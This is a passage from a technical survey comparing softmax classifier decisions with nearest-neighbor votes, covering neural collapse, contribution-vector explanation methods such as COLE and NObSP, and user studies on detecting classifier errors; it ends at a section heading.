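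The two decisions differ because the head's boundary is not midway between the classes. All three B examples are about 0.7 from the diagonal, while the closest A example is 2.1 from it. A wide strip on A's side of the boundary therefore contains no A examples, and much of it is closer to B's examples than to A's.

A probability of 0.55 at least indicates a close decision, but the probability depends on the scale of the weights. If we multiply both weight vectors by 10, the logits become 22 and 20, and the probability of A rises to 0.88, although the boundary and the neighbors stay where they were. With a factor of 100, the probability would be practically 1. The softmax head can therefore assign a high probability to one class even when every neighbor votes for another.

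Longer training would probably remove this particular disagreement. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) draws on a theorem by Soudry and colleagues about heads trained on fixed representations. If some linear head can separate the classes, training with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, almost always moves the head toward the boundary with the widest margin. For these six points, the widest-margin line through the origin is $x_2 = 0.6\,x_1$, which puts the new input in B.

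### Neural collapse

When a network trains all its layers, the representations move as well as the boundary. Papyan and colleagues studied what happens if training continues after the network already classifies practically every training image correctly. They trained 480 networks of three standard image architectures on seven datasets, with equal numbers of training images per class, and examined the best network for each combination. Four regularities emerged in the last hidden layer, which they named neural collapse:

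- Variability collapse (NC1): the representations of training examples in the same class converge on their class mean.
- Simplex structure (NC2): the centered class means, which are the class means minus the average of all training representations, become equally long and spread out as far as possible. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, four form a regular tetrahedron, and with ten classes the angle between any two is about 96 degrees.
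- Self-duality (NC3): the head's weight vectors line up with the centered class means, up to a common scale.
- Nearest class center (NC4): the softmax decision becomes the class whose mean is nearest by Euclidean distance.

Papyan and colleagues prove that variability collapse and the simplex structure imply the other two properties if the head fits the collapsed representations with either the smallest squared error or the widest margin.

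*Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews the most common theoretical explanation, the unconstrained features model. This model ignores the lower layers and lets training place each example's last hidden representation anywhere, so theorists can work out which arrangement gives the lowest loss. For cross-entropy with outputs of limited length, that arrangement has each class at a single point, and the points form a simplex. But because the model leaves out the lower layers, it can't predict where the network will place the representation of a new input.

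### From the highest logit to the nearest class mean

Write $\mu_c$ for the mean of class $c$, $\mu_G$ for the global mean, and $m_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$ for the centered class mean. The squared distance from a representation $z$ to a class mean is

$$\|z-\mu_c\|^2 = \|z-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\,m_c\cdot(z-\mu_G) + \|m_c\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the last term if all the centered means have the same norm (length). The nearest class mean is then the one with the largest $m_c\cdot(z-\mu_G)$.

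Now suppose that each weight vector is $w_c = \alpha m_c$ for some positive $\alpha$, and that all biases equal $b$. The logit for class $c$ is

$$h_c = \alpha\,m_c\cdot z + b = \alpha\,m_c\cdot(z-\mu_G) + \alpha\,m_c\cdot\mu_G + b$$

If $m_c\cdot\mu_G$ is zero for every class, the logits rank the classes from nearest class mean to farthest, so the class with the nearest mean has the highest logit. This condition holds if the global mean is at the origin or at right angles to every centered class mean. The result applies to any $z$, including one that looks nothing like the training data.

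If the condition fails, each class needs its own bias to cancel $\alpha\,m_c\cdot\mu_G$. For example, the six training points have class means (5, 1.33) and (1.5, 2.5), and their global mean, (3.25, 1.92), is far from the origin. A head that used the centered class means as weights, with equal biases, would put all six points in A. Correcting the biases makes it classify all six correctly and put the new input in B, as the neighbors do.

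Equal biases are a reasonable assumption for ordinary classifiers. According to *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026), the biases at a minimum of the cross-entropy loss must all be equal but can take any value. Binary cross-entropy, which scores each class separately, has only one optimal value for the biases. Removing the biases prevents the weights from lining up with the class means unless there are only two classes.

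The derivation fails when the class means have unequal norms, because $\|m_c\|^2$ no longer cancels. Suppose three classes have centered means (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the global mean is at the origin, and the head uses these vectors as its weights. An input at (0.3, 0.8) has a logit of 0.6 for the first class and 0.5 for the second, although it is 1.9 from the first class's mean and only 1.3 from the second's. Without biases to compensate, the head favors classes whose means lie far from the center.

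The assumption that weight vectors and class means align may not hold when class sizes differ. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* notes that the examples of each class can still collapse to a point, but that this point need not lie in the direction of the class's weight vector. The angles between the weight vectors, and between the class means, then vary with the number of examples in each class.

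The shape of the clusters also matters. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget selected training data, derives the best classifier for equally common classes whose representations form clusters of the same shape. If the clusters are round, this classifier chooses the class with the nearest mean by Euclidean distance. If they are elongated, its weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$, where $\mu_c$ is the mean of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ describes the shared shape, and these weights generally point in a different direction from the means. A well-trained head may therefore correctly choose a class whose mean is farther away.

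### From the class mean to the neighbors

The derivation so far uses only class means, whereas a neighbor vote counts individual examples. This difference doesn't matter if every training example sits exactly on its class mean and the class with the nearest mean has at least $k$ examples, because the $k$ nearest examples then all belong to that class.

Real clusters have some width. Let $r$ be the largest distance between any training example and its class mean, and suppose an input is at distance $d_1$ from the nearest class mean and $d_2$ from the second nearest. Every example of the nearest class is then at most $d_1 + r$ away, and every other example is at least $d_2 - r$ away. The vote must be unanimous for the nearest class if

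$$d_2 - d_1 > 2r$$

and the class has at least $k$ examples. With tight clusters, only inputs almost equally far from two class means fall outside this guarantee. With loose clusters, many inputs do, though the vote may still agree with the nearest mean. For the new input in the six-point example, $d_2 - d_1$ is about 2.0 and $2r$ is 2.4, so nothing guarantees a unanimous vote for B, but the vote is unanimous anyway.

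Loose clusters cause a further problem when representations have many dimensions. With ten classes, the softmax decision depends on at most nine directions in the space. If a representation has 512 coordinates, an input can move in at least 503 other directions without changing the decision. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes the standard measure of within-class variance for counting this variation, which does not affect the classifier's output.

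If the class means differ only in directions that the head uses, moving the input in any other direction changes its squared distance from every class mean by the same amount, so the nearest mean stays the same. But the training examples are also scattered in those other directions, so the move can change which of them are nearest. The neighbor vote can therefore disagree with the head even when the head matches the nearest-mean rule perfectly.

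Imbalance also affects the vote directly. A class with five training examples can receive at most five of the 30 votes, so it may lose even if the input is exactly at the class mean.

### How often the head and the nearest class mean differ

Papyan and colleagues measured how often the softmax decision on test images differed from the class with the nearest training mean. They report that this mismatch tends to zero as training progresses, but they plot it without giving exact rates. Some of their networks made many mistakes, so high accuracy alone can't explain the agreement. Their ResNet classified only 66.2% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. If its mismatch were 5%, the nearest-mean rule would have to repeat at least 85% of the network's errors.

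In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured the mismatch at each layer of three networks on five image datasets. It generally fell through the early layers and then leveled off. It reached zero well before the end of the network on MNIST and SVHN, but only in the final layers on CIFAR-100. Within-class variance leveled off sooner, and the later layers mostly pushed the class means farther apart.

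These measurements use only training images, which the networks had learned to classify almost perfectly. Zero mismatch at a layer therefore means little more than that the layer's class means are good enough to classify the training set. In the CIFAR-100 networks, the mismatch reached zero even though within-class variability didn't fall significantly during training, so a match with the class means doesn't require tight clusters.

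When images are attacked, classifications based on early layers often differ from the softmax decision. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed CIFAR-10 images by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, which made ordinarily trained networks misclassify practically all of them. A nearest-mean rule applied to the early layers still classified about 40% correctly, so the two decisions differed on at least that share of the attacked images.

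Most of that difference had probably disappeared by the last hidden layer. Su, Zhang and colleagues found that the attacked representations had moved from near the mean of their own class to near the mean of the class the head wrongly chose, with only a small difference in angle. Random noise of the same size barely disturbed the collapse. The result fits Papernot and McDaniel's account of why a vote pooled over all layers resisted attacks that fooled the head. A vote in the last layer alone would probably have made most of the same mistakes as the head.

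Language models are a harder test, because the classes are the thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). *Linguistic Collapse* lists four conditions under which researchers expect collapse:

- There is at most one more class than the representation has dimensions.
- Every class has the same number of examples.
- Similar representations never have different labels.
- Training continues past zero error.

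All four conditions fail in language modeling. The paper's 230 small models choose among 29,233 tokens with at most 1,024 dimensions, and their training lasts no more than ten passes through the data. Some tokens are far more common than others, and the same context can have different continuations. For example, over half the training sequences open with "Once upon a time", and only three-quarters of those continue with a comma.

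The weight vectors in these models didn't line up with the class means. The softmax decision still matched the nearest class mean on far more validation tokens than chance would predict, and larger or longer-trained models generally matched more often. But with 29,233 classes, a match rate can be far above chance and still be low. If all tokens were equally likely, random guesses would match about once in 29,000 tries, so a 1% match rate would be almost 300 times chance.

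Restoring one of the conditions, an equal number of examples per class, seems to help. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports that in next-token models trained this way, within-class variability fell over training, and that the class means tended to move toward the simplex structure, especially in larger models.

### How far collapse extends to new inputs

Most evidence of collapse comes from training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that collapse occurs reliably on the training set in many settings, but not on the test set. Stronger training collapse sometimes coincided with worse test performance. Su, Zhang and colleagues likewise found no collapse on test images.

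This finding is compatible with the falling test mismatch in Papyan and colleagues. The nearest-mean derivation requires the head to line up with the training means, and the bound for the vote requires tight training clusters, but neither requires test inputs to cluster. If the training set has collapsed completely, the head, the nearest mean and the vote agree on any test input, apart from ties. Scattered test inputs matter when collapse is incomplete, because more of them fall near boundaries, where small departures from the ideal geometry can change one decision without changing the other.

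Incomplete collapse appears to be normal outside small benchmarks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance ends up around 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. It attributes the remaining spread partly to strong data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), which adds variation within each class.

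*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked within-class variability while training a ResNet-50 on two photograph datasets and BERT, a language model, on two text datasets. It found no strong evidence of collapse within a standard number of training steps. Variability fell in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant. Its values on the training and held-out sets were within a factor of ten of each other. Classifiers trained for a standard number of steps therefore lack the tight clusters that would guarantee agreement with a neighbor vote, even on their training data.

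The loss can approach zero without collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) shows that training can shrink the head's weights while enlarging the representations, which keeps the logits the same and lowers the usual penalty on large weights. Whether collapse occurs also depends on the training objective. Su, Zhang and colleagues found it in networks trained on attacked images but not in networks trained with TRADES, another method for resisting attacks, although both fitted their training data.

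When a head is trained on top of a frozen pretrained encoder, only the head changes, so the representations never move toward the weight vectors. *Neural Collapse by Design* adds that such a head usually has unconstrained weight lengths and biases. Nothing then forces the equal norms and alignment that the derivation assumes.

Theory gives some reason to expect the variance within a class to be more similar on training data and new inputs when there are more training examples. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the gap between a class's training variance and its population variance is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples in the class. Going from 50 to 5,000 examples per class shrinks that bound by a factor of ten. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025)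 proves that, when the classes start out well separated, a particular two-stage training procedure produces approximate variability collapse and a small test error. Bounds like these describe averages over a class, so they are of little use for predicting what happens to individual inputs near a boundary.

A network's predictions for inputs it misclassifies tend to remain unstable even late in training. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the same network saved at different points in training. The predicted probabilities varied substantially more for misclassified test inputs than for correctly classified ones, for both a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small network on MNIST. If the softmax head's decision boundary is still shifting around an input, the neighbor vote and the softmax decision are less likely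 to agree, although the paper didn't measure this.

### Whether softmax classification is k-means clustering

Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, prove that the softmax decision always equals the class of the nearest "centroid" in the last hidden layer, which appears to make the equivalence exact without assuming collapse. K-means groups data by assigning each point to the nearest of several centers, moving each center to the average of its points, and repeating.

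The proof defines the centroids by adding the same vector $v$ to every weight vector, $Z_c = w_c + v$, where $v$ makes all the centroids the same length. Adding $v$ changes every logit by the same amount, $z\cdot v$, so the order of the classes stays the same. Because the centroids have equal lengths, the one with the largest $z\cdot Z_c$ is the closest to $z$. A bias can be treated as an extra coordinate. The theorem requires the number of dimensions to be at least the number of classes minus one. It also requires weight vectors that can all be shifted to the same length, which is impossible if, for example, three of them lie on one line.

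The softmax decision matches the nearest centroid, but the centroids come from the head's weights, not from the data. In the six-point example, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have equal lengths, so they are the centroids. The new input is closer to (1, 0), so softmax chooses A. However, the A example closest to that centroid is 3.2 away from it, while the B example at (1, 2) is only 2 away. The class means and the new input's neighbors both favor B.

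The theorem would also hold for a head with random weights, since the proof never uses the training data. The theorem covers the assignment step of k-means but not the step that moves each center to the average of its points. Hess and colleagues note that the centroids can have negative coordinates, while many networks produce only nonnegative representations, which may never come close to such centroids. Their proposed alternative to softmax uses the actual class means instead.

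Choosing the nearest centroid in the space of softmax outputs can also give a different answer from the network. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) computed a centroid for each of the ten digits in MNIST, and every pair was between 1.37 and 1.40 apart. One handwritten 6 lay about 0.7 from the centroids of both 5 and 6. The network classified it as a 6, but the nearest centroid was that of 5.

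## Neighbor searches designed to match the softmax decision

A plain neighbor search weights every coordinate of a representation equally, even those the softmax head doesn't use, and doesn't account for where the head's decision boundary lies. Some researchers have changed the search so that the neighbors agree with the head's decision more often. They either compare examples by how much each feature added to the class score or search only among training examples of the class the network chose.

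These changes raise the agreement rate, to 99.99% in some tests. But both kinds of search use the network's decision to find the neighbors, so high agreement is weaker evidence for them than for a plain search.

### Contribution vectors

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, introduced a method called COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations). It starts from the linear model, in which a feature's contribution is its value times its weight. For a softmax head, the contribution vector of a representation $z$ for class $k$ is

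$$c^{(k)} = (z_1 w_{k1},\ z_2 w_{k2},\ \dots,\ z_d w_{kd})$$

where $w_{ki}$ is the head's weight for feature $i$ and class $k$. The contributions and the bias add up to the logit. A feature with a large activation but zero weight contributes nothing, so it no longer affects which training examples are nearest.

This multiplication works only when the features feed directly into the head. If there are more layers in between, COLE uses a saliency technique, which traces the class score back through the network and gives each feature a share of it. Kenny and Keane tried layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each activation with a reference value, which they set to zero.

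For a network with a softmax head, COLE has four steps:

1. Run each training case through the network and record the predicted class.
2. Compute and store the contributions to that class's score.
3. Do the same for the new input, using the class that the network predicts for it.
4. Find the stored vectors nearest to the new one and let their labels vote.

Computing the contributions of 1,000 features for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images took Kenny and Keane a little under two hours on a laptop, and they needed to do it only once.

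### Agreement with and without contributions

Kenny and Keane judge each search by its agreement score, the agreement rate on test data expressed from 0 to 1. Their second experiment compared plain activations with DeepLIFT contributions from the same hidden layer, using one neighbor per search. The first four networks each had three convolutional and three fully connected layers, and the features came from the first fully connected layer. In the last test, a small network classified features from InceptionResNetV2, a 572-layer network pretrained on ImageNet.

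| Dataset | Number of features | Plain activations | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 | 0.9962 | 0.9999 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 128 | 0.9517 | 0.9992 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.8107 | 0.9972 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.7832 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained features | 1,000 | 0.7048 | 0.9838 |

On the standard CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, a score of 0.9999 means one disagreement, and 0.7832 means 2,168. The plain score of 0.7048 is one of the few figures available for a pretrained encoder, and it supports the suspicion that plain neighbors match the head less well when the encoder hasn't been trained on the task. Kenny and Keane expect fine-tuning the encoder on CIFAR-10 to bring both scores closer to 1.

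In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the search compared input features on seven tabular datasets, using networks with one hidden layer. Average agreement was 0.911 without weights and 0.990 with DeepLIFT contributions. Nugent and Cunningham's older method, which weights features by their influence near the input, averaged 0.933.

The test conditions favored high scores for contributions and low ones for the plain search. Kenny and Keane deliberately chose datasets on which an unweighted neighbor vote was relatively inaccurate and the network did better. They also removed every training case that the network misclassified, to allow what they call a "clean" test. In a footnote, they report that leaving those cases in made agreement worse, by an amount they don't give, but hardly changed the ranking of the methods.

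Removing misclassified cases removes the neighbors whose labels contradict the network's predictions for them. In the earlier example of the bighorn photograph, six of ten neighbors were labeled "ram", but the network classified four of those six as "bighorn". Without those four, the vote is four to two for "bighorn", which matches the network's decision.

### Whether the gain is circular

After the removal, each remaining training case has a label that matches its predicted class. A neighbor's label therefore agrees with the softmax decision exactly when the network predicted the same class for the neighbor and the input. With a softmax head, this is also exactly when COLE computed the contributions of both for the same class. The agreement score may therefore measure how well the search recovers a class that COLE already used to build the vectors.

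As an extreme example, suppose someone adds one coordinate per class to the plain activations, set to 1,000 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest. As long as the activations are small by comparison, every nearest neighbor will come from the predicted class, and agreement will be perfect. But the added coordinates contain no information about how the network reached its decision.

Contributions encode the predicted class less crudely, through their signs. If activations are never negative, as in many networks, each contribution to the head has the same sign as its weight. Two inputs with the same predicted class therefore share a pattern of positive and negative contributions, while inputs with different predicted classes usually don't.

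The six-point example shows the effect. The head has weights (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and it puts the input (2.2, 2.0) in A, although the input's three nearest neighbors all belong to B. The input's contribution vector is (2.2, 0) for class A and (0, 2.0) for class B. Each training example keeps the vector for its own predicted class.

| Training example's contributions | Class | Distance if the input's contributions are for A | Distance if they are for B |
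|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | A | 1.80 | 4.47 |
| (5, 0) | A | 2.80 | 5.39 |
| (6, 0) | A | 3.80 | 6.32 |
| (0, 2) | B | 2.97 | 0.00 |
| (0, 2.5) | B | 3.33 | 0.50 |
| (0, 3) | B | 3.72 | 1.00 |

When the search uses contributions for A, the three nearest examples vote 2 to 1 for A, which matches the softmax decision. When it uses contributions for B, the three nearest vote 3 to 0 for B. The input, the head and the training examples are the same in both cases, so the difference in the vote comes from the class supplied.

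The distortion is greatest near the boundary. Another training example at (2.0, 2.2), which the head classifies as B, would be almost identical to the input, at a plain distance of 0.28. But its contribution vector is (0, 2.2), which is 3.11 away from the input's vector for A, so the search would rank it behind the much less similar A example at (5, 1). A skeptical user would probably most want to see an almost identical case that the network classified differently.

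Kenny and Keane's results suggest that the circularity explains only part of the gain. Their two-class networks had a single sigmoid output, which gives the probability of one class, and COLE computes every case's contributions to that output regardless of which class the network predicts. On the four two-class tabular datasets, average agreement still rose from 0.947 with the unweighted search to 0.983 with DeepLIFT. On the three datasets with more classes, where COLE did use the predicted class, average agreement rose from 0.863 to 1.000.

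The improvement on the two-class datasets can't come from supplying the class, so it is evidence of a closer match to the network's outputs. A natural explanation is that contributions add up to the score, apart from a constant, so two cases with nearly identical contributions must have nearly identical scores.

However, the perfect scores occurred only where the calculation used the predicted class. Kenny and Keane noticed that multi-class problems had higher agreement and suggested that the softmax layer's additional weights might separate the classes more finely, but the use of the predicted class is at least as plausible an explanation. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain is circular. Using the predicted class doesn't guarantee a gain either. On a thyroid dataset with several classes, the search using contributions from layer-wise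 relevance propagation scored 0.983, slightly below the unweighted search's 0.988.

### The defenders' reply and a fair control

Defenders of contribution vectors are open about the role of the predicted class. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) say that the method finds neighbors with similarly important features that the network puts in the same class as the input. On this view, an explanation should show cases that the network treated alike, so a training example that it classified differently is unsuitable, however similar it looks.

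Using the network's decision to find neighbors is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the network treats similar inputs. But agreement then can't be evidence that the method works, because the method selects neighbors partly for sharing the predicted class. Keane and colleagues nevertheless treat the close match in predictions as credible evidence that the neighbor system has captured the network's decision process.

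A fair control would have to separate the benefit of weighting the features from the benefit of supplying the class. One option is to compute each case's contributions to every class and place them side by side in one long vector. For features that feed directly into the head, the squared distance between two cases $z$ and $z'$ is then

$$\sum_i \Big(\sum_k w_{ki}^2\Big)(z_i - z'_i)^2$$

This is an ordinary neighbor search in which each feature counts according to the size of its weights across all classes. Features with no weight in the head still drop out, but the predicted class does not affect the distances. In the six-point example, both features get a weight of 1, so the distances match those in the plain search and the vote is 3 to 0 for B. The search using contributions for A produced a vote for A only because those contributions took the class into account.

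Another useful test would give the search the class with the second-highest probability. If the neighbors then switched to that class, as they do in the six-point example, their labels would offer little independent support for the decision.

The plain search should also use a later layer. Kenny and Keane took activations from the first fully connected layer, while DeepLIFT started at the output and so drew on the weights of every later layer. Yadav and Chaudhuri found that plain search agreed most with the softmax decision at the last layer, at 0.881 on CIFAR-10, also with one neighbor. They used a different network, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a plain search in the last hidden layer with several neighbors would be a stronger baseline. Both searches should use the full training set, including the misclassified cases.

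Researchers could test the claim about similarly important features by comparing contribution neighbors with plain neighbors drawn only from the predicted class. Both sets would agree with the network almost by construction, so any advantage of contribution neighbors would have to come from something other than their labels.

### NObSP

*NObSP*, a recent method, also searches among contributions. It estimates how much each activation just before the head adds to a class score. It does this with a projection meant to avoid counting the same information twice when features overlap. To retrieve neighbors, it compares the contributions to the network's predicted class by cosine similarity.

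The paper tested this search with a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For each of 10,000 validation images, it found the eight nearest among 100,000 training images and measured neighborhood purity, the share of those eight whose label matches a given class. Mean purity was 0.654 for plain activations and 0.713 for contributions, and the median rose from 0.875 to 1.

It isn't entirely clear whether the researchers measured purity against the predicted class or the true class. They define it against the predicted class, but they attribute the lower mean to misclassified images having neighbors from the wrongly predicted class. Under their definition, such neighbors would raise purity, so the explanation makes sense only if they measured it against the true class. Accuracy in the paper's other tests fits that reading. A ResNet-18 correctly classified 75.9% of TinyImageNet images,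 and purity against the true class would be close to that figure if nearly all neighbors matched the predicted class.

The paper proposes low purity as a warning that a prediction may be wrong. But a user who doesn't know the true class can only measure purity against the predicted class, so a confident but wrong prediction can have perfect purity.

In one such mistake from the paper, the network classified a picket fence as a space heater with a probability of 0.90. The four contribution neighbors shown were all space heaters, whose grids resemble the slats of a fence. The four neighbors by plain activation included two picket fences, a hint of the error that was missing from the contribution neighbors.

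The contribution search supported correct predictions more consistently than the plain search. For one correctly classified camel, the contribution neighbors were four camels, while the plain neighbors included African elephants. *NObSP* acknowledges that contribution neighbors can reinforce errors and recommends also checking plain neighbors. It has no user study, so it is unknown whether people would detect more errors with both sets.

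The method is also discontinuous at the softmax boundary. *NObSP* proves that contributions to a fixed output change continuously with the input. But when an input crosses the boundary, the predicted class changes and the search switches to contributions for a different output. The contribution vector can therefore jump even if the input barely changes, as it did for the two nearly identical points in the six-point example.

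### Showing only neighbors from the predicted class

A simpler way to make the neighbors match the softmax decision is to search only the training examples labeled with the predicted class $c$. Every neighbor then votes for $c$ regardless of the representation, so the agreement rate is always 100% and contains no information.

Papernot and McDaniel used this restriction on the photograph of Barack Obama throwing a football, which the network had misclassified as "basketball". After they cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class showed tennis players.

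Images chosen this way can still offer a clue about which features matter. The images of tennis players, like the cropped photograph, showed a green background, white clothing and a raised hand. But researchers would need to test the network on altered images to learn which of these features affected the new prediction.

Differences between the two sets of neighbors are also hard to interpret without knowing what the classes contain. Seven of the ten basketball players were black, while all the tennis players were white. If about 70% of the images in the "basketball" class show black players, ten images chosen at random from that class would include seven such images on average. The neighbors alone therefore don't show whether skin color influenced the decision.

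Some systems don't show users all the neighbors, even when a neighbor vote makes the decision. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, 20 neighbors vote, but users see at most five, all from the winning class. A class could win with seven of the 20 votes, and users would still see five images that support it. The system's confidence score is the number of votes for the winning class, so it preserves some of the missing information.

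### How the neighbors affect error detection

Neighbors that match the decision can make mistakes look reasonable. Kenny and Keane show a handwritten 6 that their network classified as a 0, together with three training zeros that look rather like sixes. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) argues that the network's answer was reasonable "on the basis of its experience", because its training data included such zeros. These images may help a developer understand the mistake, but a user deciding whether to accept the answer could easily take them as evidence that it is right.

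*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two user experiments with 349 people in total. Those who saw neighbors from a twin-system judged the network's misclassifications to be more correct. People trusted the classifier less once its error rate exceeded 4%.

People also did badly at catching mistakes on bird images. In an earlier study cited in *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), users accepted 81.5% of wrong predictions when they saw examples only from the predicted class. Many bird species look alike, and the search picks the examples of the predicted species that are nearest to the input image, so a wrong prediction can look plausible.

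Neighbors chosen without regard to the predicted class may be more useful for this purpose. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, gave people a labeled image and asked whether a two-class network would classify it correctly. People predicted better when they had information about the image's nearest neighbors, found using features from the network's lower layers. This information also seemed to sometimes change people's own view of what the image showed. The study didn't compare these neighbors with a class-restricted set, so it doesn't show which help more.

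### Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, choose examples that are typical of the predicted class rather than the class members that most resemble the input. Their method is for people who don't know the subject well, who they say had struggled with ordinary example-based explanations. Ford and Keane (2022) studied the role of expertise in an experiment with 96 people.

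The method first finds the image regions that matter for each class. LIME identifies candidate regions in individual images by hiding parts of each image and measuring how the prediction changes. SAGE, which estimates importance over many images, then helps select up to seven regions per class. The method also builds a prototype for each class by taking the median value of every pixel across that class's training images.

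When the network predicts class $c$, the method gives each training image $N$ in that class the loss

$$L = \rho \sum_{i} \big\| M^i \odot (N - P_c) \big\|^2$$

Here, $P_c$ is the prototype, $M^i$ is a mask that keeps only the $i$-th important region, and $\rho$ is a constant that Ford and Keane set to 1. The three images with the lowest loss become the explanation.

The input doesn't appear in this formula. If all training images in the predicted class are candidates, as in the description of the ranking, then every input classified as a 4 gets the same three fours as its explanation. According to another passage, a neighbor search first retrieves candidates from the predicted class, which would let the input influence the choice if that search kept only a shortlist. Either way, the selected images show what the class typically looks like and are only loosely neighbors of the input. On average,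 they were farther from the input than ordinary contribution neighbors (6.87 against 4.92) but closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55).

Ford and Keane (2025) tested the method with 98 English speakers, using handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Participants saw 36 digits, half of them misclassified, each with three training images from the predicted class. One group saw the typical examples, and the other saw neighbors chosen by a version of COLE that multiplies activations by the head's weights.

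| Measure | Typical examples | Contribution neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of misclassifications, from 1 to 5 | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Rated correctness of correct predictions, from 1 to 5 | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Share of right judgments | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Share of wrong judgments | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Seconds per digit | 12.93 | 15.68 |

The typical examples helped people notice errors without making them doubt correct predictions, likely because a misclassified digit looks out of place beside typical members of the wrong class, whereas contribution neighbors include the atypical members that resemble it. The groups didn't differ significantly in trust, satisfaction or how helpful they found the explanations.

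The improvement was fairly small, and it came from one dataset of clean, centered digits. No group worked without examples, so we can't tell whether either display was better than none. Half of the predictions were wrong, far more than most people would tolerate in a working system, which may have made participants unusually suspicious.

### Examples from several likely classes

Nguyen and colleagues show users the nearest training image from each of the five classes with the highest softmax probabilities. The network's output still determines which classes appear, but users can compare its first choice with four alternatives.

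In one study, 60 people had to accept or reject the network's label for a bird. Those who saw five images from the predicted class were right 54.55% of the time, and those who saw one image from each of five classes were right 64.58% of the time. With one image per class, a vote would always be a tie, so the benefit must come from comparing the images themselves.

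## What a disagreement can mean

When the neighbor vote and the softmax head choose different classes, the network may have made a mistake, but the vote may also be wrong. A neighbor may carry the wrong label, or the input may lie near a boundary between classes or be unlike anything in the training data. Someone may have altered the input to fool the network, or the network may have learned a shortcut. The disagreement may even vanish if the search uses another layer or more neighbors. More than one of these can be true of the same input. (A network that has memorized its training data also drifts away from its neighbors on new inputs, but that is a fault of the whole network, not something peculiar to one input.)

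### A mislabeled neighbor

Rajani and colleagues noticed that when the vote differed from the network's decision, the search sometimes retrieved a training example with a wrong label. They tested this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither. They deliberately mislabeled 10% of 1,666 training pairs. Then they compared BERT's decision on each validation pair with the label of the nearest training pair, and flagged the training pair as possibly mislabeled if the two differed.

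The suspects included 73% of the corrupted pairs (a recall of 0.73), and 84% of the suspects were corrupted (a precision of 0.84). That is about 145 suspects, of which about 122 had wrong labels. The baseline, which checks the training pairs with the highest loss first, would have had to check about 65% of the training set, or nearly 1,100 pairs, to find as many.

Precision would probably be lower in a cleaner dataset. Roughly 23 of the 1,500 correctly labeled pairs became suspects. At that rate, about two-thirds of the suspects would be false alarms if only 1% of labels were wrong.

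There were surprisingly few false alarms. With the original labels, BERT misclassified about a quarter of the test pairs, and each mistake could have made a correctly labeled neighbor look mislabeled. Apparently the neighbors' labels usually matched BERT's decision even when BERT was wrong.

Random label errors are also easier to find than the ones people make. Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, scored each training image by how many of its ten nearest neighbors shared its label, with closer neighbors counting more. On four sets of medical and industrial images, the score reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.83 (1 is perfect) for random errors, but only 0.51 when they swapped labels between similar images from different classes. They chose the images to swap by a neighbor search on features from the same kind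 of network, which made this test especially hard for the score, but annotators do tend to confuse things that look alike. Training the feature extractor on the noisy labels made the score about 14% worse on average.

To check whether wrong labels explain a disagreement, one can recount the votes using the network's predictions for the neighbors instead of their labels, as Wallace and colleagues do. If the recount matches the softmax decision, the network's predictions for some neighbors differ from their labels, and a person can look at those neighbors to see which is right. If the network has memorized the wrong labels, the recount won't help, but a mislabeled neighbor may still stand out because its own neighbors have a different label.

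Test labels can also be wrong, which affects any count of how often the vote or the head was right. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images that their pooled vote assigned, with high credibility, to a class other than the labeled one. Among the handwritten digits and house numbers, they found images with clearly wrong or debatable labels, such as a 4 labeled "9". They found no such labels among the traffic signs.

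### An input near a class boundary

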